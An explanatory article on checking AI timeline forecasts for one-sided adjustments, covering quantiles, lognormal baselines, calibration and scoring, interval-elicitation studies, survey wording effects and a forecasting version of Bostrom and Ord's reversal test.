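# Reversal tests and structured elicitation of accelerating scenarios for AI timelines

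## AI timeline forecasts and adjustments that point one way

An AI timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date at which artificial intelligence reaches a defined milestone, such as the ability to do any job a person can do from a computer. Forecasters commonly start from a trend or a model, then use their judgement to adjust the result for things the trend leaves out, such as a war, a new law, an unforeseen obstacle or a discovery. Reversal tests and structured elicitation are ways of checking those adjustments. A reversal test checks whether a forecaster would accept the same kind of reason if it pointed the other way. Structured elicitation uses a fixed procedure to draw out people's judgements. Here, the procedure has forecasters describe how AI could arrive sooner than they expect as well as later. This exercise may change a forecast without making it more accurate,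 so the two effects need separate evidence.

### Why one date is not enough

Most forecasters give a few quantiles rather than a whole distribution. The 10% quantile is the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that the milestone will have been reached, and the 50% quantile is the median. The tails are the parts of the distribution beyond the outer quantiles. In AI forecasts they are usually lopsided, because the milestone cannot arrive before today but could arrive many decades late.

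In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord shows that giving a single year hides how uncertain a forecast is. His example is a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval (from the 10% to the 90% quantile) ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord objects that almost anyone who hears "four years" will understand something like three to five. Ord's own forecast, for AI that transforms the world, is wider still, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years.

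Confusing the most likely year with the median can also make forecasters seem to have changed their minds when they haven't. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project complained that the Washington Post had compared the group's old most likely year, 2027, with Kokotajlo's new median. His median had moved later, from 2028 to the end of 2030, but by less than that comparison suggests.

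A forecast date is also hard to interpret without its conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments). The milestone was a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

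The 2050 median is a conditional forecast, which assumes that some other event has happened. Multiplying the 80% probability of that event by the 50% conditional probability gives roughly a 40% unconditional chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4). The result is approximate because the two panel medians may come from different people. Since 40% is below 50%, the unconditional median is some years later than 2050.

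### An example baseline

In this example, a forecaster predicts when AI will be able to do any remote job as well as a strong professional. The baseline forecast, made before any of the exercises, counts from 1 January 2027 and gives the remaining time a lognormal distribution with a median of 5 years. It puts a 10% chance on arrival within 1.5 years and a 90% chance on arrival within 16.7 years. These numbers are invented for illustration.

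"Lognormal" means that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, so distances from the median work as ratios. For example, the chance of waiting less than half the median equals the chance of waiting more than twice the median. The spread, calculated from the outer quantiles, is ln(16.7 / 5) / 1.28 ≈ 0.94, where 1.28 is the number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve to its 90% point. The chance of arrival within *t* years is then Φ(ln(*t* / 5) / 0.94), where Φ is the cumulative bell curve.

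| Chance of arrival | Years from 1 January 2027 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 | mid-2028 |
| 25% | 2.7 | August 2029 |
| 50% | 5 | January 2032 |
| 75% | 9.4 | June 2036 |
| 90% | 16.7 | September 2043 |

The most likely arrival date is near the start of 2029, but the chance that the milestone has arrived by then is only about 17%. A lognormal assumes that the milestone eventually arrives, so anyone who thinks it may never arrive has to set aside a probability for that first, much as the expert panel did with its 80%.

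Real forecasts fall on both sides of this baseline. The expert panel's forecast is far slower. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecast, is much faster. It gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028, compared with about 4% in the example baseline.

### How a one-sided adjustment enters

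A shock is an event outside the baseline that would move the arrival date later (a delay) or earlier (an acceleration). A forecaster makes a one-sided adjustment by changing the baseline after considering reasons to move the date in only one direction.

Suppose the forecaster starts from the median of January 2032 and thinks of a war that cuts off the supply of advanced chips, then of a licensing law that makes developers wait for permission before training large models. Both seem plausible, so the forecaster moves the median two years later, to January 2034, and stops. Both reasons are valid, but the forecaster never asked what could bring the date forward, such as a much cheaper training method, a surge of state funding, or AI systems that speed up AI research. The size of the shift therefore depends partly on which side the forecaster happened to think about.

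The opposite error is just as easy to make. A second forecaster starts from the same baseline, thinks only of breakthroughs, and moves the median two years earlier, to January 2030. The results below assume that each forecaster stretches or shrinks every waiting time in proportion.

| Forecast | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile | Chance before 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | mid-2028 | January 2032 | September 2043 | 29% |
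| Delays only | February 2029 | January 2034 | spring 2050 | 18% |
| Breakthroughs only | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2037 | 50% |

The instruction "two years later" is incomplete because it doesn't specify how to shift the forecast. If the first forecaster had added two years to every date instead of stretching the waits, the chance of arrival before 2030 would have dropped to 4%, and the chance before 2029 to zero. A war and a law that might never happen are not enough reason to rule out arrival before 2029.

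*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) multiplies ten probabilities to estimate the chance that AI will do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. Five of the ten are the chances of avoiding derailment by regulation (70%), by delay that AI itself causes or advises (90%), by war (70%), by pandemics (90%) and by severe depressions (95%). Their product is about 0.38. None of them can exceed 100%, so each can only lower the final estimate.

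Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipate the objection and concede that a product of ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They respond that they chose generic steps, which leave room for different routes to the milestone, and that each probability assumes the earlier steps have succeeded. In such a world, they assume, companies build chip factories and power plants far faster than today. This is a fair reply for the five factors that aren't derailments, since those can include accelerations. But the estimate leaves out the possibility that a war or a government speeds the work up, because both appear on the list only as derailments. The estimate would still be low without the derailments. Removing all five raises it from 0.4% to about 1.1%, while the panel judging the contest they had entered held views from roughly 10% to 45%.

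AI progress sometimes accelerates more than a baseline forecast predicts. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published forecasts from its model of AI progress. Lifland and colleagues report that even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. That month METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an assessment of the AI developer Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues read it as implying a factor of 1.7 and moved their forecasts sharply earlier. One surprise cannot show that the model's probability was wrong, though they did look for faults in the model. Forecasters who rely on judgement can also depart from a model in either direction. Eli Lifland had previously placed one milestone later than the group's model did and another earlier.

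Treating delays and accelerations unequally can be justified. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so anyone using their numbers to forecast what will actually happen has to add delays, and need not find accelerations to match. Reversal tests and structured elicitation therefore look for reasons forecasters have missed, without requiring equal adjustments in both directions.

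Survey results need the same care. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Half gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a milestone, and half gave probabilities for fixed years. This difference in wording shifted the answers considerably. On the main question, about machines that accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. But respondents had to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", with no matching instruction to leave out positive surprises. Adjusting the 2047 date for a possible war therefore restores a risk the question excluded, while adjusting it for a possible breakthrough may count the breakthrough twice, because respondents could already have included it.

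### Telling whether a forecast was any good

Forecasters are calibrated when events happen as often as their probabilities imply. For example, if someone gives each of ten events a 70% probability and seven happen, the match is exact. For timelines, about one milestone in ten should arrive before the 10% quantile of its forecast, and about half before the median.

Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked two earlier rounds of the researcher survey in this way. The 2016 respondents did well. Of the milestones he could grade, six came later than their median and six came earlier. In 2022 a mostly new group answered the same questions, and nine milestones arrived before the median and none after it. Eight of the nine fell outside the respondents' 90% interval. Part of this was a real failure, because several of those milestones had already happened when the survey went out. But the nine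 are not independent tests. ChatGPT, released three months after the survey closed, met five milestones by itself, and a single surprise that drives many outcomes can make a forecaster look very good or very bad.

Most recent errors in AI forecasts have been underestimates of the pace of progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had expected much slower progress than occurred, AI experts somewhat slower, and company leaders slightly faster. Todd himself had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

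Even a forecast that deliberately allows for acceleration can be too low. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast the length of software tasks that AI could complete with a 50% success rate by the end of the year, measured by how long a human expert would need. Extrapolating the long-run trend gave a little under 20 hours. She raised her median to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, with 20% and 80% quantiles of 15 and 40 hours. By March she expected more than 100 hours, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

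Other checks are less lopsided. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that median forecasts were close on most of the tests it covered but 20 percentage points too low on one, Cybench. An older analysis published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy found that participants in a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and research publications. The recent misses are therefore a good reason to search harder for accelerations, but they do not establish how large an adjustment should be. A forecaster who has already rebuilt the baseline on 2026 data would count the same misses twice by taking another year or two off the timeline because of them.

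Calibration alone is a weak standard, because a forecaster who gives the long-run average every time can be calibrated but useless. Scoring rules reward both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the milestone arrives before 2030, the baseline's 29% scores (0.29 − 1)² ≈ 0.50. The log score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and scores closer to zero are better. In the same case, the baseline's log score is ln 0.29 ≈ −1.24.

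The Brier and log scores are both proper, so forecasters get the best expected result by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes 29% expects a Brier score of about 0.206 from saying so, and a worse 0.218 from saying 18%. The two rules differ most near zero. If an event happens, having cut its probability from 4% to 0.4% only worsens the Brier score from 0.92 to 0.99, but it worsens the log score from −3.2 to −5.5. The choice of rule therefore matters a good deal for anyone who has lowered the probability of early AI arrival to near zero.

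### Four ways to look for the missing side

In a reversal test, the forecaster reverses a reason for an adjustment and asks whether it would still have been convincing. In a premortem, the forecaster imagines that AI has arrived disappointingly late and writes down why. A preparade follows, in which the forecaster does the same for a surprisingly early arrival, welcome or not. A shock list gives the probability and size of each possible delay or acceleration, so that the forecaster can compute their combined effect. A red team looks for faults in the forecast, with some members arguing that its dates are too early and others that they are too late.

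## Asking separately for the early and late ends of a forecast

Reversal tests, premortems and the other exercises need a starting forecast with an early end, a late end and a median. People tend to put the two ends too close together, a kind of overconfidence psychologists call overprecision. When people give 90% intervals for future quantities such as stock prices, only 50–60% of the outcomes fall inside (Jain, Mukherjee and colleagues, *Unpacking the Future*, 2013). One easy way to try to reduce overprecision is to ask about each end separately and leave the median until last.

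### The questions in order

1. Fix the milestone. The forecaster writes down what AI has to do, who will judge whether it has done it, and the day from which to count. "Any remote job" needs more detail, because a laboratory demonstration and a product that companies can buy could be years apart. Grace and colleagues told researchers to think about feasibility rather than adoption, and suspected that some may have answered about adoption anyway.
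2. Ask for the chance that the milestone never happens. A distant cut-off also works, such as the year 2100 in the Forecasting Research Institute's question. All the later questions assume that the milestone does arrive.
3. Ask for the early end, the 10% quantile. The forecaster then writes down what could make AI arrive that soon, and moves the date if the reasons look stronger or weaker than expected. In the running example, the forecaster answers mid-2028 and writes that AI systems might soon do most of the work of designing their successors.
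4. Ask for the late end, the 90% quantile, again with reasons. The example forecaster answers September 2043, because computing power might become too expensive to keep expanding.
5. Ask for the median, which here is January 2032.

Setting aside a chance of "never" mostly affects the late end. If the forecaster gives it 10%, the example baseline describes only the other 90%, and the chance of arrival within *t* years becomes 0.9 × Φ(ln(*t* / 5) / 0.94). The 10% quantile barely moves, from 1.5 years to 1.6, and the median goes from 5 years to 5.7. But the 75% quantile goes from 9.4 years to 12.4, and the 90% quantile disappears, because the curve approaches 90% without ever getting there. (The calculations below use the original baseline.)

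Some surveys cannot record the view that a milestone may never be reached. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) asked AI researchers in 2019 for three points each and fitted a smooth curve to each set of answers. The curve always rises to 100%, even for a researcher who holds that view. Zhang and colleagues think this is partly why their combined curve rose so steeply, and they advise caution about its late end.

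### Wider intervals and better intervals

Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, asked people for numerical facts, such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight. In one format, participants gave a single range that they were 80% sure contained the answer. In the other, they gave a number that they were 90% sure was too low and, separately, a number that they were 90% sure was too high. Both formats describe an 80% interval. The single ranges contained the true value 39% of the time and the separate bounds 57%, still 23 points short of the 80% target. The usual explanation, which *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020) attributes to Soll and Klayman, is that people draw on broader evidence when they have to give more than one number.

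Soll and Klayman also found that intervals were sometimes only 40% as wide as they needed to be. Multiplying the width by 2.5 would correct those intervals, but the psychologist Jon Baron thinks that no mathematical correction will work consistently, though some psychological techniques might help a lot (*An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges*, 2025).

A later experiment gave less support to asking for separate bounds. In *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) had 103 Pittsburgh residents predict the city's high temperature one month ahead in three formats: a single 90% interval, separate 5% and 95% bounds, and the researchers' own method, SPIES (Subjective Probability Interval Estimates). In SPIES, participants saw the whole range of temperatures divided into nine bins and assigned each bin a probability,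 with the total equal to 100%. The researchers then built a 90% interval by starting from the most likely bin and adding neighbouring bins.

| Format | Average width | Intervals containing the true temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Single 90% interval | 23.6°F | 74% |
| Separate 5% and 95% bounds | 33.2°F | 74% |
| SPIES | 31.8°F | 88% |

The separate bounds were about 40% further apart than the ends of the single intervals, but they contained the true value no more often. Eight very extreme answers raised their average width, so the typical interval widened by less than the table suggests. Each resident also answered in all three formats, so earlier answers may have influenced later ones. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a wider interval is a better one.

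SPIES did better than ordinary intervals in two further experiments. When 116 online participants predicted the temperature in Washington, DC, SPIES intervals contained the true value 74% of the time and ordinary 90% intervals 29%. When 334 people estimated the years in which twentieth-century American presidents first won election, the figures were 77% and 54%, and the SPIES intervals were twice as wide (36 years against 18). People's best guesses, measured by the midpoints of their intervals, were no closer to the truth with SPIES in any of the three experiments.

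Bin width also affects how wide a forecast is. In the Washington experiment, participants with twenty bins put some probability in 6.4 of them on average, and participants with ten bins in 4.2. The twenty-bin group used more bins, but those bins were narrower, so their distributions covered a smaller range overall. A forecaster might therefore give a narrower distribution for AI arrival with one-year bins than with five-year bins.

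Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, doubt that SPIES makes people less confident. They suspect that some participants feel obliged to put a few percent in bins they consider impossible, which would widen the intervals without changing what they believe. To avoid this problem, they ran ten experiments that measured confidence with the same questions in every group. Participants predicted sports scores or other people's preferences, and some also assigned probabilities to a full set of bins. Everyone then rated the chance that their prediction was right or close to right.

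Filling in the bins usually made people more confident. In one experiment, American football fans rated the chance that their prediction would land within five points of the actual score 4.3 percentage points higher if they filled in the bins than if they only made a prediction. In two basketball experiments, the increase was a little over 5 percentage points. The football fans were overconfident, expecting on average about a 60% chance of landing that close when 38% of their predictions did. In the basketball experiments, ticking the bins that might contain the answer, without giving them probabilities, did not raise confidence. SPIES intervals were still wider than ordinary ones in most of the studies where Hu and Simmons compared widths.

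The two sets of results are compatible because a person can assign some probability to unlikely bins and still become more confident in their best guess. Readers of a timeline forecast see the distribution, not how the forecaster feels about it, so the extra width can still be useful to them. But some of that width may come from the form's layout rather than the forecaster's beliefs about AI. This is a reason to ask for the early and late ends separately, with written reasons, and to use bins only as a check.

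Haran and colleagues also found signs of a lasting benefit. Participants who had already used SPIES gave wider ordinary intervals, 20.8 years against 15.6. Hu and Simmons could not reproduce this effect in a separate study.

Asking for the median last is meant to keep forecasters from building both ends around it, but the evidence for doing so is weak. In an experiment with 1,816 participants, Hu and Simmons found that the effect of bins on confidence did not differ significantly depending on whether participants gave their best guess before or after the interval or bins. Best guesses were slightly more accurate when they came first, though the difference was barely statistically significant. The order in the list above is a reasonable precaution, but it is unlikely to help much.

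Time unpacking instead has the forecaster work up to a distant date through nearer ones. For example, a forecaster would give a range for a share price next month before giving one for three months' time. In a series of experiments, some with professionals, Jain and colleagues found that this widened people's intervals and improved their calibration. Because a very wide interval can be accurate but useless, they also scored overall performance with a penalty for vagueness, and the unpacked forecasts still did better. Even a single intermediate date helped substantially.

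Time unpacking needs adapting for AI timelines, where the unknown is the date itself. A forecaster could estimate the longest software task AI will be able to complete at the end of 2027, then at the end of 2028, before estimating the arrival date. Alternatively, the forecaster could give a separate probability of arrival in each year, although people who split a possibility into parts tend to give the parts too much probability in total. Jain and colleagues' results make either version worth trying, but forecasting a price on a fixed date differs from forecasting the date of an event that may never happen.

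### Asking for a year or asking for a probability

The procedure above uses fixed-probability questions, such as "By what year is there a 10% chance?", which give a probability and ask for a date. Fixed-year questions, such as "What is the chance by 2030?", give a date and ask for a probability. A consistent forecaster would produce the same curve either way, but in surveys, AI researchers have produced different curves depending on which type of question they were asked.

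The surveys by the research group AI Impacts are still some of the best evidence on how question wording affects forecasts, though the forecasts themselves are now mainly of historical interest. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, people consistently gave later forecasts when asked fixed-year questions than when asked fixed-probability questions. The effect appeared for human-level AI, for most of the individual tasks and occupations, and in most of the tests that AI Impacts ran with online workers. Zhang and colleagues found the same effect in 2019, when researchers who answered fixed-probability questions gave timelines 57% shorter than those who answered fixed-year questions.

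In 2023 the fixed-probability group gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task within 17 years, while the fixed-year group gave the same chance within 34 years. Grace and colleagues do not know which form of the question is more accurate, so their headline date of 2047 gives the two equal weight.

The fixed years may be part of the cause. The 2023 respondents usually gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and a question that mentions 50 years could make a wait of several decades seem normal. The surveys weren't designed to test this explanation. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, puts the gap at about 20 years in each AI Impacts survey and treats it as a sign that most AI researchers do not have clear and consistent predictions.

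Describing the milestone differently had an even larger effect. In 2016, researchers who were asked the general question directly put a 50% chance about 40 years away. Those who first considered several specific occupations, and then the automation of all occupations, put it 90 years away. Among people answering fixed-year questions, the same change lowered the median chance within 20 years from 10% to 0.01%. The gap was similar in the 2023 survey, where the date with a 50% chance was 2116 for all occupations, 69 years later than for all tasks.

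Grace and colleagues are not sure what caused this. The wordings differed in several ways, and only the question about tasks ruled out major disruption to science. Something like one-sided adjustment is another possible cause. Before the question about all occupations, respondents gave dates for four jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of a job that is hard to automate may have pushed their final answer later, and they were not also asked to think of ways that automation could happen all at once.

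*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) used both question forms to ask AI experts and members of the public to guess the views of their own group and of the other. The groups ranked in the same order under either form, but answers in years have no upper limit, and a few were enormous. When members of the public guessed what the public would say, their median year was 2050 and their mean was 2118. Medians are therefore better for comparing forecasts from before and after an exercise, since one or two people could move a mean by decades.

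The Forecasting Research Institute announced that its average expert saw a 23% chance of a "rapid" AI scenario by 2030. In November 2025, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objected to presenting the answers as probabilities, because the experts had estimated what share of the panel would say that the rapid scenario was the closest match to reality. An expert could expect 23% of colleagues to choose that scenario while thinking it very unlikely. The institute then corrected its report, according to *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

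### Comparing forecasts before and after an exercise

Changing a question's wording can easily affect a forecast more than an exercise does. In the earlier example of a one-sided adjustment, the forecaster moved the median from 5 years away to 7, a factor of 1.4. Switching question forms changed the answers by a factor of 2 in the 2023 survey and about 2.3 in the 2019 survey.

Suppose that a premortem and a preparade bring the example forecaster's median forward by a year, from January 2032 to January 2031, and shorten every waiting time in proportion. If the second round repeats the original questions, the new forecast will show this change. But if the first round asked for years and the second asks for probabilities, the forecaster's waits might double, as they did between the two groups in 2023. The median would then be January 2035, and the exercise would seem to have moved it three years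 later. A wording effect of 25% would hide the change completely, because it would lengthen the new four-year wait to the original five years.

Changing how the forecaster gives an interval can also mislead. Suppose the first round asks for a single interval and the second asks for each end separately, and the baseline's spread grows by a factor of 1.4, as the average interval width did in Pittsburgh. The median stays the same, but the chance of arrival before 2028 rises from 4% to 11%. This rise comes only from the change in the question, but it could be mistaken for evidence that the forecaster takes very early arrival seriously because of the preparade.

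| Forecast | Median | Chance before 2028 | Chance before 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | January 2032 | 4% | 29% |
| One year earlier, same questions | January 2031 | 7% | 38% |
| One year earlier, but asked for probabilities instead of years | January 2035 | 1% | 15% |
| No change of mind, but asked for each end separately | January 2032 | 11% | 35% |

These factors may be too large for a single forecaster, although the direction of the error is more predictable than its size. The 2023 comparison was between different people, who were thinking about waits of decades. Also, someone who has just given a set of dates will probably try to be consistent with them.

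The simplest protection is to ask exactly the same questions in the same order both times. This worked for the AI Impacts surveys, which used both question forms in each round. Even the fixed-year form alone gave 34 years in 2023, shorter than the combined figure of 37 years in 2022, so the change of opinion was too large for the choice of form to explain.

Fixed-probability questions have tended to produce earlier forecasts than fixed-year questions, so it is also worth asking for the probability of arrival by at least one fixed year in each round. Suppose that the forecaster, after giving the baseline dates, puts the chance of arrival before 2030 at 15% instead of the 29% that the curve implies. Combined with the dates, this implies a 10% chance of arrival before mid-2028, only 5% over the next year and a half, and then 35% in 2030 and 2031. This is possible, but few people could give a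 reason for it. The forecaster should settle on one set of numbers before starting the exercises, because otherwise a correction of this inconsistency will look like an effect of the first exercise.

A group can give half its members fixed-year questions and the other half fixed-probability questions, keeping each person on the same form throughout. If the exercise shortens the forecast waits by a similar proportion in both halves, the question form is unlikely to be the cause.

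## Reversing an adjustment to see whether its reason still holds

After recording a baseline, the forecaster checks the reasons for moving away from it. A reversal test takes a few minutes and needs no new data. Two philosophers devised the original version for questions about what would be good, and only part of their argument applies to questions about dates.

### The original test

In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Bostrom and Ord wanted to detect status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. One study they cite offered Californian electricity customers six combinations of reliability and price. Among customers with reliable service, 60% preferred to keep it and 6% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that a second group had. In the second group, 58% preferred to keep their own service and 6% chose the more reliable one.

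Bostrom and Ord's main example is a safe, affordable way of raising human intelligence. Many people think the results would be bad on balance, because inequality might grow or cleverer people might invent worse weapons. Bostrom and Ord ask these people whether it would be good to lower everyone's intelligence a little instead. Most would presumably say no, which commits them to the view that today's average is a local optimum, better than anything slightly above or below it. But a quantity that can take many values usually has few local optima, so it would be a coincidence if the present value were one. Bostrom and Ord therefore put the burden of proof on anyone who rejects both changes to explain why the present value is best. If they can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

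People can sometimes meet this burden. Evolution may already have produced the best value, as it probably has for the size of the heart relative to the body. The cost of changing may also outweigh the benefit. Making everyone four inches taller, for example, would mean altering clothes, buildings and vehicles for no obvious gain. Bostrom and Ord also consider arguments from risk and from the view that only benefits to particular people count. They think none of these four arguments works against raising intelligence.

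Bostrom and Ord's double reversal test is for people who object that any change is costly or risky. Suppose a poison in the water supply is about to cause mild brain damage, and a gene therapy would permanently raise intelligence by just enough to offset it. Most people would use the therapy. Years later the poison begins to disappear, so intelligence will rise above its old level unless someone intervenes. Hardly anyone would add more poison to prevent that. But the population would then become more intelligent than today's, which is the outcome the critics rejected at the start. Bostrom and Ord conclude that there is a strong case for the therapy even without the poison.

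Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord recognise, and that they missed a way to meet the burden of proof. Bostrom and Ord do accept some limits. For example, the test is less decisive for large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain an optimum than a narrow one.

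### From good changes to probable dates

The test applies even more narrowly to forecasting, because a forecast date has no local optimum. A forecaster who refuses to move a median of January 2032 in either direction is not relying on a coincidence, since the median is supposed to be the date with equal chances on either side. The forecaster does need to explain moving it in one direction for a reason they would have ignored if it had supported a move in the other.

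The burden of proof is also lighter, since a forecaster may fail to find a matching acceleration because none exists. A reversal test can therefore show that an adjustment's direction has no support, but it can't show what the right adjustment is.

The double reversal test has a rough counterpart in forecasting. Suppose a ban on chip exports leads a forecaster to add 18 months to their median forecast, and governments lift the ban a year afterwards. The forecaster should then take most of those months off again. Some of the delay will remain, because nobody can recover the lost work, but the forecaster should be able to say how much. Someone who counts each new obstacle but ignores its removal will end up with a later and later forecast for no good reason.

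Any reversal also needs a definition of "equal size". The two-year delay in the running example lengthened the median wait from 5 years to 7, a factor of 1.4. Shortening the original wait by the same factor gives about 3.6 years, so the proportionally equal acceleration is about 1.4 years. Measuring size in plain years doesn't work for large shocks, since a five-year wait can grow by six years but can't shrink by six.

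### Reversing the event

The simplest form of the test replaces a delay with an equally likely acceleration of equal size. Suppose the forecaster sees a 20% chance of a war that cuts off the supply of advanced chips and multiplies every waiting time by 1.4. Allowing for this risk moves the median about four months later, to May 2032. The forecaster then imagines a 20% chance of a cheaper training method that divides every waiting time by 1.4, and asks whether that would have moved the median four months earlier.

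If the forecaster would have dismissed the training method as speculation, the war needs to meet the same standard. The forecaster can count both, drop both, or explain why they should be treated differently. One good explanation is that the baseline trend already includes a steady flow of better training methods, while no such war happened in the years the trend covers. It would be a bad explanation to say that a war is easier to picture.

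It also helps to ask whether the same event could have the opposite effect. A war might destroy chip factories, but it might also lead a government to spend heavily on AI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's list of derailments doesn't include this possibility.

### Reversing the evidence

Forecasters also adjust because of studies, and they can usefully ask whether the same study would have convinced them if it had found the opposite. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested this kind of reversal in two experiments with a total of 150 participants. One experiment examined how people judge new evidence about social issues, and the other examined how they check their impressions of someone's personality.

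*How to overcome bias* (Stafford, 2017) describes an experiment in which people with strong views for or against the death penalty read research on whether it deters murder. Some were told to be "as objective and unbiased as possible", like a judge or juror. Others were told to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated the study the same way if its results had supported the other side. Those told only to be unbiased still thought the evidence supported their own view. Those who imagined the opposite result did not favour studies on their own side, and their views did not become more extreme.

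In both experiments, including the one on personality, Lord and colleagues found that considering the opposite reduced bias more than an instruction to be fair. Most timeline forecasters already intend to be fair. If the result carries over to them, that intention will do little to reduce their bias, but asking a specific question about each study might help.

The 1979 experiment that Lord and colleagues built on is better evidence about how people rate studies than about how their opinions change. Its participants favoured studies that supported their own side and reported that reading mixed evidence made their views more extreme. Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the experiment with 118 people, who each read one study for the death penalty and one against it. Supporters rated the study for it as 3.2 points better conducted than the other, and opponents rated the study against it as 2.8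 points better. Both differences are close to those in the original experiment.

But Guess and Coppock also randomly assigned people to different mixes of evidence, which the 1979 researchers had not done. Both supporters and opponents moved in the direction of the evidence they read. A forecaster who is too harsh on a study showing slow AI progress may therefore still move in the right direction after reading it. Reversing the evidence would correct the forecaster's rating of the study but could have a modest effect on the final forecast.

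Related experiments have studied anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has just seen, which is a risk for anyone who starts from a model's output. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts who listed arguments against a suggested value were less influenced by it. The benefit was less consistent in *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, where participants rated suppliers after seeing a high anchor. Those who considered the opposite lowered their average cost rating from 6.21 to 5.75, about a third of a standard deviation. One of two quality ratings fell by a similar amount, but the other hardly changed, and the drop in the service rating was too small to distinguish from chance. Even the larger drops were statistically significant only in a one-sided test.

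Considering the opposite can also change a judgement without improving it. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes two ways the technique might work. People may settle between their first view and the alternative, or they may feel less certain and move to a middle answer. Either would help a forecaster who started too far to one side and harm one who started in the right place.

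Kokotajlo's estimate of how much AI speeds up programmers is a good case for trying the test on AI evidence. In August 2026 he put the speed-up at a factor of 2. A METR study had found only 1.04 to 1.2, while estimates in an April survey of Anthropic staff averaged 4. He treated METR's lower figure as roughly a minimum, because METR thought people who expected AI to help them had been less willing to take part. He and his colleagues also suspected Anthropic's staff overestimate the benefit.

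Suppose METR had found a factor of 3. The same recruitment problem would have meant the true figure was probably higher still. The problem is a reason to adjust upwards whatever the result, so Kokotajlo's treatment of it passes the test. A small sample is different because it weakens high and low results equally, so a forecaster who complains about it only when results are low fails the test.

### Reversing the revision

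The last form concerns the forecaster's own future changes of mind. A forecaster who gives a 29% chance of arrival before 2030, but expects on average to give 35% next month, should give 35% now. Today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold later, weighted by their likelihood.

Moves up and down don't have to be equally likely. Suppose a test result is due next month. The forecaster sees a 25% chance of a strong result, which would raise the probability of arrival before 2030 from 29% to 44%, and a 75% chance of a weak one, which would lower it to 24%. The average is still 29%, since 0.25 × 44 + 0.75 × 24 = 29. The forecaster will probably move down, but a move up would be three times as large.

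The passing of time produces the same pattern. In the example baseline, AI has a 4% chance of reaching the milestone during 2027. If it does, the probability of arrival before 2030 becomes 100%. If it doesn't, and nothing else changes, the probability falls to 26%. The forecaster can therefore be 96% sure of lowering the probability without having made a mistake.

The rule that revisions should average zero applies to the probability of a fixed event and to the average arrival date, but not exactly to the median. In the same example, a year without arrival moves the median from January 2032 to about April 2032. A consistent forecaster should expect the median to drift slightly later in most years.

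To use this form, the forecaster picks a fixed event, such as arrival before 2030, and guesses how far its probability might rise or fall over the next six months and how likely each move is. If the possible rises outweigh the possible falls when each is weighted by its likelihood, the forecaster should raise the probability now. A story about the trend in other people's forecasts is not a substitute for this comparison.

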